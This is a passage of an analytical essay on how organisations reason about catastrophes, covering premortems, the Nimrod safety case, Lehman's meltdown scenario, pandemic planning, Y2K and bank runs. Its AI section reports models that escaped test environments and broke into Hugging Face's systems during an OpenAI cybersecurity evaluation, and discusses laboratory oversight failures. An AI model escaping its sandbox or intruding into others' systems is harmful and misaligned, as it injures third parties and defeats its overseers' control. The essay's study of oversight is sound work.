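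Godard's objection depends on Jonas requiring certainty that an action is harmless. Jonas could instead apply his rule only when someone can describe how the action would lead to disaster, much as Ord and colleagues dismiss the dangerous pencil because nobody can suggest a plausible mechanism. But a plausible mechanism is a kind of evidence, so the rule would no longer rest on possibility alone.

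Godard also found people in French public life applying this reasoning to dangers much smaller than the end of humanity. During a scandal over contaminated blood, an official advising France's highest administrative court argued that, without certainty, a hypothesis nobody had refuted should count as valid. Some food companies went further and restricted vegetables from fields where farmers had spread sewage sludge, in case customers worried about unknown toxins. If this became widespread, towns would have to burn the sludge instead, which costs about twice as much and which nobody had shown to be safer.

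In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme* (2006), Godard defends the precautionary principle, under which governments should act early against a serious and irreversible danger even if the science is uncertain. He stresses that the measures must be provisional and proportionate, so officials still have to judge how large the danger is and how good the evidence is.

The premise would justify spending if it meant that the accident is likely enough to matter. But that is an empirical claim and may be false. Managers who have evidence for it can act on the evidence and do not need the premise. Without evidence, they would have to believe the claim for no reason, which they probably cannot do. *Acceptance Without Belief* (2002), a philosophy paper, points out that a person offered $1,000 to raise an arm can decide to raise it, but people cannot decide to believe something in the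 same way. A regulator who ordered managers to believe that a meltdown was likely might get them to say so, but not to believe it.

### What a supposition can do

Anyone can suppose that a wave floods a plant's generators and work out that the reactors would then melt. This reasoning doesn't establish whether the wave will come, so a colleague who thinks the wave is impossible can agree with every step and refuse to pay for a backup without contradicting himself.

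That is roughly what happened to the TEPCO trainee's calculations about unit 5, because the staff did not expect such a wave.

Supposing that an accident will happen is more useful to people who give it some small probability, because doing so can show them how bad it would be. In the model, a manager who puts the chance of a flood at one in 10,000 and its cost at 1,000 spends nothing on precautions. If working through the flood shows that it would cost 1,000,000, the manager should spend 4.6, even though the estimated chance is the same. The exercise might also turn up a precaution cheap enough to be worth buying even though a flood is very unlikely.

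### Acting on something you do not believe

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes belief, a disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People cannot choose their beliefs directly, but they can choose what to accept. Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) adds that it can be reasonable to accept something in one situation and not in another, because the practical pressures differ. It also distinguishes acceptance from supposition and pretence.

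A common rule of gun safety is to treat every gun as if it were loaded. A soldier who has just emptied her rifle follows this rule when she decides where to point it, although she believes it is empty. But she would be foolish to assume the rifle is loaded when packing ammunition for a patrol. The rule protects the people around her on the rare day when she is wrong about the rifle, even if she has no doubts that day.

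Defence in depth applies the same idea to a whole plant. In 1996 the nuclear safety group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency described five levels of defence: preventing faults, catching those that occur anyway, controlling the accidents that designers planned for, limiting a severe accident, and protecting people outside the plant. Engineers working on the fourth level assume that the first three have failed. They don't have to believe this will happen, and they shouldn't expect it to if their colleagues have done good work.

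The drawback of planning for a danger one does not believe in is that the money will often be wasted. Suppose managers are sure that a danger is negligible, but a regulator makes them plan as if its probability were one in 100. If the possible loss is 1,000, they spend 2.3 on precautions. If they were right, they have wasted almost all of it. If they were wrong and the true probability was one in ten, the spending cuts the average loss from 100 to 10. The rule pays for itself if managers who feel this sure are wrong more than about one time in 40. Managers can't learn how often they are wrong by examining their own confidence, but a regulator who has dealt with many confident managers might be able to estimate it.

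Acceptance is also easier to inspect than belief. An inspector can see whether a plant's managers have moved the batteries upstairs in case of a flood, but not whether they believe one could happen.

Organisations can formally accept a danger without thinking it through. Japan's planners had provided for a nuclear accident but apparently not for the radiation it would release. Hatamura told reporters that the country's off-site centres for managing nuclear emergencies were unusable in 2011 because they had no protection against radiation. In a separate paper, Hatamura writes that radioactivity kept workers from opening valves at the plant, and that they could not open them remotely.

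### What the premise leaves out

Assuming that an accident could happen covers only the accidents that someone has identified. Hatamura observed that the Japanese had fully considered earthquakes but had made almost no preparations for tsunamis. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, he warned that even people who think they have thought of everything will have missed something.

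One solution is to specify what could be lost instead of what could cause the loss. The American B.5.b measures, for example, applied no matter what had destroyed part of the plant. The description can be too broad, though. "Something could go wrong" covers every accident but doesn't help anyone decide what to buy.

Hatamura also warned that focusing too much on prevention gets in the way of preparing to limit the damage. He estimated that a field needs about 200 years to experience enough failures to understand them, and nuclear power had existed for only about 60. He thought engineers could shorten this period by learning from accidents in other fields, so a reactor designer might have learned something from the Titanic's lifeboats.

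Another problem is that assuming the worst can itself become reassuring. A company that has announced that it assumes the worst may conclude that it is safe. It then repeats the original mistake, except that it now trusts its own humility instead of its equipment. The new safety myth that Suzuki describes in Japan is an example. Official reports can have the same effect. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, which carried out the ten-year review, complains that inquiry reports are normally shelved and nobody checks whether their recommendations were carried out.

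The company could also assume that its policy of assuming the worst might fail. But its managers could become complacent about that assumption too, and about any they added after it, so the series would never end.

This regress doesn't defeat the premise, because precautions can protect people who still have some false confidence. A waterproof door keeps water out even if its owner is complacent. The regress does show that a company worried about its own complacency should check what it has done instead of making another assumption.

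A few checks can be enough to provide the assurance that assumptions cannot. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company has adopted the premise that a catastrophe could happen but has not done what it requires. An outside inspector who catches four out of five such failures cuts the chance of an undetected one to 6%. A second, equally effective inspector who works independently cuts it to about 1%, but if the second inspector only reads the first one's report, it stays at 6%. A realistic drill, which Hatamura also recommended, can reveal physical failures, such as a door that does not close, regardless of what the managers assume.

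### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that telling people a catastrophe is possible will never be enough to prevent it. In his 2005 talk *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he argues that people fail to prevent catastrophes mainly because they do not believe what they already know. He quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed both probable and impossible. When the war came, Bergson was struck by how easily it had become real.

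Dupuy argues that people believe a catastrophe is possible only after it happens, when it is too late to prevent it. If they do prevent it, it continues to seem impossible and their efforts look wasted.

Dupuy takes this problem of the successful warning from Jonas. *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* quotes Jonas's defence of alarmists whose predictions did not come true: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." Dupuy illustrates the problem with a story by the philosopher Günther Anders, in which Noah, tired of being ignored, dresses in mourning. When people ask who has died, he says they have, in tomorrow's flood. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that the prophecy "may become false".

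There is an ordinary explanation for how a warning can be right even though the disaster never comes. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), Dupuy gives the example of a French traffic service that announces when the roads will be busy. The service forecasts what would happen if drivers kept to their plans, so the forecast is not wrong if they change them and the roads stay clear. Boeken and colleagues treat the Covid-19 forecast the same way.

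Dupuy agrees that this reasoning is logically sound. It assumes what he calls "occurring time", in which the future branches into several possibilities and a prevented catastrophe is one that did not happen. He objects that people do not fear a possible catastrophe enough, because they can always hope for a different future.

His alternative, "projected time", is the basis of what he calls "enlightened doomsaying". He set it out in a 2002 book, published in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022). In projected time the future is as fixed as the past, and people imagine themselves looking back from a point after the catastrophe. Their reactions to the future they foresee help to produce it, so a forecast is stable only if those reactions bring about what it describes. Dupuy's example is postwar French economic planning, in which planners looked for a picture of the future that was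 attractive and believable enough for people to make it come true.

This is harder to do with a disaster. If people believe a forecast of disaster and prevent it, the forecast was false. If the forecast is that all will be well, they relax and the disaster may come. Dupuy's solution is to forecast that people will avoid the catastrophe "barring an accident". He gives the accident a tiny weight, ε, which must not be zero. If it were, there would be no catastrophe in the future to fear, and people would stop trying to avoid one.

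This forecast resembles the calibrated belief in the model of precautions, which needs no special theory of time. Dupuy denies that ε is an ordinary probability and compares the future to a quantum system in which the catastrophe and its absence are both present. But it is hard to see what this adds, since a small ordinary probability can also give people a reason to stay careful.

A stable forecast is also not necessarily safe. In the model, managers who settled at a stable forecast ran ten times the risk of managers who asked what would happen without precautions. That question requires comparing branches, the way of thinking Dupuy wants to replace.

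In his 2020 article, Dupuy calls it absurd to claim that being certain of disaster gives people the best chance of avoiding it. He criticises the French "collapsologists", who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation, for confusing what is certain with what is necessary. A future event is certain if somebody knows that it will happen. For Dupuy, an event becomes necessary only when it happens, and from then on it is true that it was always going to happen. This distinction is difficult to turn into advice for somebody running a power station.

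*Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), by the philosopher Corry Shores, sets out the theory and finds several gaps in it. If the predicted dates keep passing without a catastrophe, the list of failed predictions starts to look like a record of possible futures that did not happen. And if people could fix the future by projecting it, they might do better to project a safe one. Shores's main objection is practical. Dupuy needs people to coordinate around a shared picture of the future, but some of the most powerful, such as those who profit from fossil fuels, would lose by it. People who notice this may give up. Shores also reports an objection by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas that people who cannot see how to put the theory into practice may just hope for luck.

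Shores describes a simpler version, in which the catastrophe is inevitable but has no date, so people can always postpone it. Dupuy rejects this version, partly because it might discourage people, but it makes sense in terms of ordinary probability. If a plant ran for ever with a 1% chance of an accident each year, it would certainly have one eventually, after 100 years on average. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would postpone the accident to 1,000 years on average, but it would still be inevitable. Real plants, however, eventually close. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one accident would be 33% at the higher rate and 4% at the lower one, so nobody at the plant has to regard an accident as inevitable. The idea fits nuclear war better, since humanity has no planned end.

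Dupuy is also only partly right about what people believe, since some bidders in McClelland and colleagues' insurance experiments took a small risk very seriously. He cites an English researcher's finding that communities seem to recognise a danger only to the extent that they think it has a solution. This fits Sheeran and colleagues' finding that worry changes behaviour more when people trust the precaution. If these findings are right, showing managers an affordable waterproof door may do more to make them act than convincing them that a flood is fated.

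His most practical idea is to look back on the disaster as if it had already happened. A team can do this in a premortem, by imagining that its plan has failed and explaining why, without having to believe that the future is fixed.

### When the premise protects people

For people who do not already believe in the danger, the premise that a catastrophe could happen is useful mainly as something to accept and act on. Whether it protects them depends on what it commits them to do.

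The assumed scenario should be detailed enough to show which preparations would help. A planner could agree that a severe accident might happen and still build an emergency centre without protection against radiation. It would be much harder to leave out that protection after accepting that the plant has lost all power for three days and that the air outside is radioactive.

People who assume a catastrophe could happen also need a budget, or a rule about when to stop. A budget limits how much they spend on a danger that may not exist, which partly addresses Godard's worry about treating every possibility as certain. It also makes neglect easier to notice, because a manager who loses interest has to cancel something. In 2008 TEPCO had a detailed scenario, the 15.7-metre wave, but Muto could send it for more research without setting a deadline or paying for any protection in the meantime.

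A stopping rule is better when the main decision is whether to carry on. Suppose NASA had agreed before the first shuttle flight that if hot gas damaged an O-ring, it would stop flying until engineers had fixed the joint. Then, on the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers would not have needed to prove that the cold was dangerous.

Somebody must also check the work and be able to raise objections that managers cannot ignore. TEPCO's tsunami engineers objected, but their superiors could overrule them without explaining the decision to anyone outside the company. An outside inspector who can stop the work is harder to overrule, but only if the inspector knows enough to see the problem and does not depend on the company's goodwill.

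A rule that every ship must carry a lifeboat seat for each person aboard would meet all these conditions if inspectors could keep a ship that broke it in port. The scenario is that everyone has to leave the ship, for whatever reason, and the number of people aboard sets the number of seats needed. White Star would have had to obey such a rule even if its managers were still sure the Titanic could not sink. The crew would also have needed to practise filling and launching the boats to get passengers into those seats.

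## What happened when organisations made the assumption

The assumption is easiest to test as a premortem, because researchers can ask some people to imagine that a plan has already failed and give others a different exercise. These experiments can't include a real disaster, so evidence about disasters has to come from organisations that assumed the worst for their own reasons. Some of them took the assumption much more seriously than others.

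### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. In this exercise, the leader tells the team to assume that its project has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would usually leave out to be polite. They then take turns reading out their reasons, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. Collins retells one of Klein's examples in *The premortem*. A previously silent member of a military software project warned that the program would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

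Klein's article relied on an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or possible. Certainty affected the explanations more than timing did. When people took the event as certain, their explanations were longer, drew more on specific episodes and contained about 30% more reasons.

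Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein wrote that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%, but Collins points out that the study did not find this. If a premortem adds three reasons to a team's list of ten, and all three are imaginary, the team has more to check and has learned nothing.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu and assigned them to five conditions, which included listing the plan's pros and cons, listing only its cons, and doing a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after the premortem as after either kind of list. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose again, most in the premortem group.

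The students may have been right to feel more confident, since they had just tried to improve the plan. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether their confidence was most accurate before the exercise, after it, or after they proposed solutions. Losing confidence corrects complacency only if the confidence was too high. A premortem that made people equally pessimistic about good and bad plans wouldn't help them tell the two apart.

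In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave a smaller problem to 53 students, who imagined that their university had suffered a possible security breach and had given everyone five days to change their passwords. Some did a premortem, explaining why this plan had failed, some explained why it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. The students who imagined failure lost more confidence than the others, and the effect was large (0.81 standard deviations). In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference, though a sample that small would probably have missed a modest one.

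It is less clear that people need to imagine the failure as certain. Two earlier experiments compared the premortem with asking people to describe a worst case. In one, with 72 participants, the methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In the other, with 82, the premortem produced more reasons.

### Whether the plan changes

Losing confidence makes a team safer only if the team then does something differently. Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins describes, studied this by randomly assigning 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and training each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, and to recommend changes. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had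 used.

The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they recommended more effective changes. They were also better at spotting serious problems that people had missed in the real case on which the scenario was based. This is the best evidence that a premortem improves a plan on paper, although the study had only 101 participants, in about 20 teams. The teams also had no stake in the torpedo, because none of their members had designed it or promised it to an admiral.

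*Premortem light (2016)* tested a short version of the premortem on people who had to carry out their plans. Forty-eight officer cadets worked in small teams on six field challenges, using the premortem for half of them and their normal planning method for the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans and fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and the course took no longer overall. However, changing a plan at that stage takes very little effort, and a team finds out within minutes whether the change was good.

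Results are less encouraging when a change means giving up something the team wants. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was one of the main worries, yet few teams cut their designs back. The study had no comparison group, so some teams might have done less without the premortem, but it shows that people can identify a danger, write down a remedy and still not change the plan.

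The largest set of experiments, reported in Gandhi's *Problems with Premortems* (2021), found the same gap. Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer ran three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it were no more likely to act to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction. They also blamed their imagined failures more on causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck.

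In the model of precautions, this second effect can cancel the first. People spend something on precautions only if the believed probability of failure, multiplied by the possible loss and the effectiveness of precautions, is more than 1. Someone who was spending nothing, and who now thinks failure is twice as likely but precautions are half as effective, still spends nothing. However, blaming luck may be accurate in fantasy football. The participants were also individuals making personal predictions, while Klein designed the exercise for teams with a plan they could fix.

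Officials have another reason to be wary of the exercise. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in the US government, warn that the results, or even the news that one took place, may leak to Congress or the press and undermine support for a policy. They add that participants can use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. That probably made people more candid, but it also means that nobody can check later which warnings the officials acted on. TEPCO similarly feared that preparing for an accident would look like admitting a danger.

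### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. To do the job properly, its writers must start by assuming that the system may be dangerous, because they have to find the hazards and show that something controls each one. Britain's armed forces had a safety case for the Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan.

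Nimrod XV230 was lost on 2 September 2006 with all 14 people aboard. It had just refuelled in the air when fuel touched a hot pipe and started a fire. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) names the organisations responsible for the safety case as the manufacturer BAE Systems, a project team at the Ministry of Defence and, in an independent role, the research company QinetiQ. They worked on it from April 2001 to March 2005 and spent more than £400,000. According to the passages in London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*, Haddon-Cave concluded that they had missed the key dangers because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", having flown successfully for 30 years.

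The record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had changed. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that three design flaws, dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989, each contributed crucially to the accident. When work on the safety case began, the Nimrod had been flying with all three flaws for only about 12 years. By the rule of three, 12 years without a catastrophic fire are compatible with an average of one every four years across the fleet. Haddon-Cave also thought that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

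Engineers who think they already know the answer can fill in the forms correctly without learning anything. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as a documentary exercise instead of an analytical one. Having the finished document may have been worse than having none if it reassured people who would otherwise have kept asking questions, though nobody can measure that effect.

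Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and saved the aircraft (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Unlike the engineers, he knew where the fire had started, but the last of the flaws had been in the design for more than a decade, so there was something to find. His evidence for complacency is less clear, because he blamed "incompetence, complacency and cynicism" together, and an incompetent team can miss a hazard however worried it is. He also described years of reorganisation and funding cuts at the ministry in a 2013 speech (Judiciary of England and Wales, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*). The belief that the aircraft was safe probably did most harm among the people who received the safety case, since it gave them no reason to read it critically.

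### Lehman's "meltdown" scenario

The Nimrod's engineers never seriously considered the accident, but analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers accurately described theirs three years before the bank collapsed.

In August 2005, Lehman Brothers forecast the losses on securities made from recent subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit histories. The forecast covered five scenarios for house prices and gave each a probability. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) reported it but called the bank "Bank B". Foote, Gerardi and Willen identified the bank as Lehman in a later paper, quoted in the blog post *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*.

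| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | 1–6% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | 1–6% |
| Base | slowing to +5% | 50% | 1–6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices fell slightly faster than in the analysts' meltdown scenario. By 2008, expected losses on comparable securities were between 17% and 22%, depending on the assumptions, and a later estimate was about 22%. The analysts had considered a meltdown but did not treat it as a basis for action. They did not discuss its consequences, although their own tables implied widespread defaults and downgrades, even among highly rated securities.

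Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so the crash does not prove that 5% was too low. The case against the estimate has to rest on what people knew in 2005. Analysts at another bank reassured readers that American house prices had not fallen nationally in any year since at least 1972. By the rule of three, 33 years without a fall can't rule out a chance of about one in four that prices would fall within the next three years, though most falls would have been milder than a meltdown. The record is even weaker evidence because house prices tend to keep moving in the same direction, so the years are not independent trials. The optimistic scenarios also had little historical support, since prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

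Löffler (2008) found that ordinary statistical models, using data available in 2005 or earlier, would have produced stress scenarios worse than the fall that followed, with probabilities in the range that banks say they prepare for. So even a bank that thought a crash unlikely should have been ready for one. Löffler suspects that risk managers did not use their tools or that their superiors overruled them.

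*Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* presents it as bewildering that experts could work out how much they would lose if house prices fell, which it considers a hard question, but not whether prices would keep rising, which it considers an easy one. Perhaps the first question was easier than it looks, because the analysts could compare many cities. In an example from Gerardi and colleagues, prices in Greeley, Colorado had risen by only 6% since borrowers took out their loans, and 20% of the loans were delinquent. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen by 88% and 2% of the loans were delinquent. For the second question, the analysts had only one national price history, and it contained no recent fall.

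The loans themselves had also done well. Foote, Gerardi and Willen found that most of the riskier kinds of mortgage made between 2000 and 2005 succeeded, including loans with no down payment. The rating agency Standard & Poor's had given its top rating to more than 6,000 mortgage securities since 1978, and only 0.07% of them had defaulted by the end of 2004.

Standard & Poor's made the opposite mistake to Lehman's. It assumed a severe fall in house prices, as a rating agency had to, but its model underestimated the losses that would follow. In September 2005 it supposed that prices would fall by 30% over two years for the homes securing half the loans in a pool and by 10% for the rest. It calculated losses of only 5.8% and concluded that no investment-grade security would even be downgraded. Analysts at one bank objected that their own figure for the same scenario was more than twice as high.

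Investors who took the meltdown seriously could have protected themselves. The cost of insuring the lower-rated securities did not change in 2006 and began to rise only in early 2007. If the analysts' 5% estimate had affected decisions, some investors would have bought this insurance or held fewer of the securities. But the Lehman analysts were writing for clients and did not set the bank's own limits, so even an emphatic warning might have changed nothing at Lehman. Confidence in house prices also persisted after the evidence no longer supported it. One bank's analysts found signs of "stabilization" month after month as prices fell, and in September 2007 they announced that prices were near the bottom, but the title of their next report began with "UGLY!"

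### Planning for the wrong pandemic

For years before Covid-19, British officials ranked pandemic flu among the gravest risks to the country, and their planning assumed a worst case of about 820,000 deaths. Even so, the retired judge Heather Hallett concluded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) that Britain had been ill prepared for a catastrophic emergency and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

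The risk assessments had a separate entry for new infectious diseases other than flu, but its worst case was no more than a few hundred deaths. The government's main strategy, which dated from 2011, was about flu. It was based on the assumption that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. Officials therefore had little in place for mass testing and contact tracing, and had barely considered a national lockdown or what it would do to schools and businesses.

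Planners had good reason to worry about flu, which had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But the SARS outbreak of 2003 had shown that a coronavirus could spread between continents and kill about one in ten of the people it infected. Planners could have kept flu as their top priority and still asked how they would respond to a disease that spread more slowly and was easier to contain. American nuclear regulators had done something similar when they told operators to prepare for losing part of a plant, whatever the cause.

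In 2016 officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in an exercise called Alice, which raised questions about quarantine and tracing. A larger exercise that year, Cygnus, simulated a severe flu pandemic and showed that the country's plans were inadequate for one. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. Some of the work had stopped because officials had switched to preparing for a no-deal exit from the European Union, an example of what Turner called a decoy.

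These planners accepted that a catastrophe could happen, wrote detailed scenarios and ran drills. They were more complacent about their preparations than about the danger. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked Britain second in the world, and Hallett called the widespread belief that the country was well prepared dangerously mistaken. To counter this belief, she recommended measures including a national exercise at least every three years, with published results, and an independent body to check readiness.

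It is uncertain how many lives better plans would have saved. Ministers would still have had to decide quickly about a virus nobody understood, and a good contact-tracing plan helps only if they use it early.

### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem is the best-known case of widespread alarm among organisations followed by little disruption. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. A program might reject a valid bank card, miscalculate somebody's age or stop working. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting the dates, and the worldwide cost is usually estimated at several hundred billion dollars.

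Very little broke down on 1 January 2000. Power grids, banks and airlines kept working, but there were some failures. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, got the ages of pregnant women wrong and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still disagree about whether this was a success for preparation or a waste of money. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point out that countries, small firms and schools that had done little to prepare had little trouble. Defenders such as Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the problem, reply that engineers had found and corrected many serious faults beforehand. They add that many of the countries that spent less also depended less on computers, and that everyone benefited when the big software companies fixed their products.

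A quiet New Year in a well-prepared country can't show whether the preparation was needed. Suppose the chance of a serious national breakdown without preparation was either 50% or 1%, and that preparation would have cut it to 1% in the first case and to nearly zero in the second. A quiet night was then about 99% likely in the first case and almost certain in the second. Countries that did not prepare are more informative. If five of them had each faced an independent 50% chance of a breakdown, all five would have escaped only 3% of the time, compared with 95% if the chance was 1%. Five escapes therefore favour the sceptics by about 30 to one, but only if those countries were unprotected, which the defenders deny.

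Better evidence comes from tests run before the date. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see whether a particular system would fail. A bank whose payment system crashed in the test had a good reason to fix it, whatever happened in Italy. A school whose only affected program printed the wrong date on letters could have waited until January to fix it. The total bill may therefore have been too high even though much of the work was necessary.

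The problem also suited the premise unusually well because it had a known cause and a fixed deadline. Managers could not put off the work for long without someone noticing. TEPCO's managers had no such deadline and could always wait for one more study of tsunamis.

### AI developers

Unlike the Japanese nuclear industry before 2011, which held to the "safety myth" that a severe accident could not happen, leading AI developers have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies also test new models for dangerous abilities, pay people to attack their systems, and publish policies on the precautions that more capable models will need.

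Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that a laboratory can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens within the processes. Commercial pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to delay a release. Each release without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even though that model is more capable. Safety researchers may record a worrying result but lack the authority to act on it, or the result may never reach the people who decide. The laboratory also largely writes, runs and enforces its own tests.

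The clearest example in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. During development, Boeing gave the program more authority over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Somebody assessed each change and found it acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the regulator. According to the paper, Boeing also pointed to the program's good record in a military tanker aircraft, where it worked differently.

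Barkett and colleagues chose the 737 MAX, Challenger and Three Mile Island because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". Companies that make safe products also face deadlines and keep some information in separate departments, so finding these pressures at an AI laboratory does not establish how likely a disaster is. Much of their evidence about the laboratories comes from researchers who resigned publicly, a group that probably includes few people who were satisfied with their employer's safety work.

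Their argument would also be impossible to refute if both following a safety process and neglecting it counted as signs of drift. But their recommendations suggest some things an outsider could check. One is whether safety staff can stop a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for shipping it. Others are whether managers answer objections in writing, and whether each new generation of models needs its own evidence of safety, with earlier releases counting only as precedent. Barkett and colleagues also recommend premortems before release, although Gandhi's experiments give little reason to expect people to act on the findings.

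Kroll and colleagues make a related complaint about AI companies' "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and documentation that nobody has shown to improve safety. The Nimrod's safety case would be another example. Kroll and colleagues also describe a program that selected patients for extra medical care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias but still missed it, because they used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Less is spent on Black patients in the United States than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs.

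An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tests more directly whether a developer that talks about danger acts on warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating their cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several signs in the preceding weeks that models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI missed signs and failed to act on them.

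Missing a warning sign and failing to act on it need different explanations. If nobody looked at the records, the company needed better monitoring, and its staff may already have been worried enough. If staff saw that a model had left its test environment and let the work continue because no harm had followed, they were treating a near miss as a success, as NASA did with the O-rings. The purpose of the tests may have made this mistake easier to make. In an evaluation of hacking ability, a model that exploits a flaw can look like a good test result when it is a warning about the security of the systems around the test.

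OpenAI's general belief in catastrophic risk gave staff no specific reason to stop on any given day. A rule could have given them one, for example by requiring that any escape from a test environment halt all similar tests until someone outside the team had explained the escape. Many of the halts would have been over trivial escapes, but staff would not have had to decide each time whether the escape was serious.

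## When believing in a catastrophe makes things worse

Fear of some disasters makes them more likely. Savers who expect their bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and a government that expects an attack may start the war it wanted to avoid. By contrast, a rule that halts tests after every escape slows testing but doesn't make escapes more likely. Precautions can also cause a different kind of harm from the one they guard against, as when an evacuation kills frail people who would have survived at home.

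### A bank run in numbers

Banks lend money for years but let depositors withdraw it at any time. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that under this arrangement, fear of failure can cause even a sound bank to fail. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a numerical example.

A hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank. The bank puts the money into projects that pay 2 for every 1 invested if they run to the end, but only 1 if the bank stops them early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left at the end among the rest.

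| Early withdrawals | Money left invested | Final payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 36 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 23.2 | 1.16 |
| 79 or more | 0 | 0 |

If only the 25 withdraw, the others do better by waiting, because waiting pays 1.81 and withdrawing pays 1.28. But someone who expects 60 people to withdraw does better by joining them, because waiting would pay only 1.16. Depositors who can wait do so unless they expect more than 56 withdrawals, in which case everybody runs.

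So two forecasts come true once people act on them, 25 withdrawals and 100, although the bank's investments are equally good in both cases. Depositors who are certain that the bank is safe turn out to be right, as do depositors who are certain that it will fail. In the model of precautions, more worry never made the accident more likely, and only one belief was calibrated. Here more worry makes the failure more likely, so a line showing the outcome for each belief rises and can meet the diagonal, where belief and outcome match, more than once.

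Depositors who think a run is impossible protect the bank by leaving their money in it, but managers who think so have no reason to prepare for a run.

Correcting a false rumour may not stop a bank run. Diamond points out that a newspaper story about a bank's troubles could start one even if many depositors knew the story was wrong, because they might expect others to act on it. For a correction to work, each depositor has to know that the others have been reassured too.

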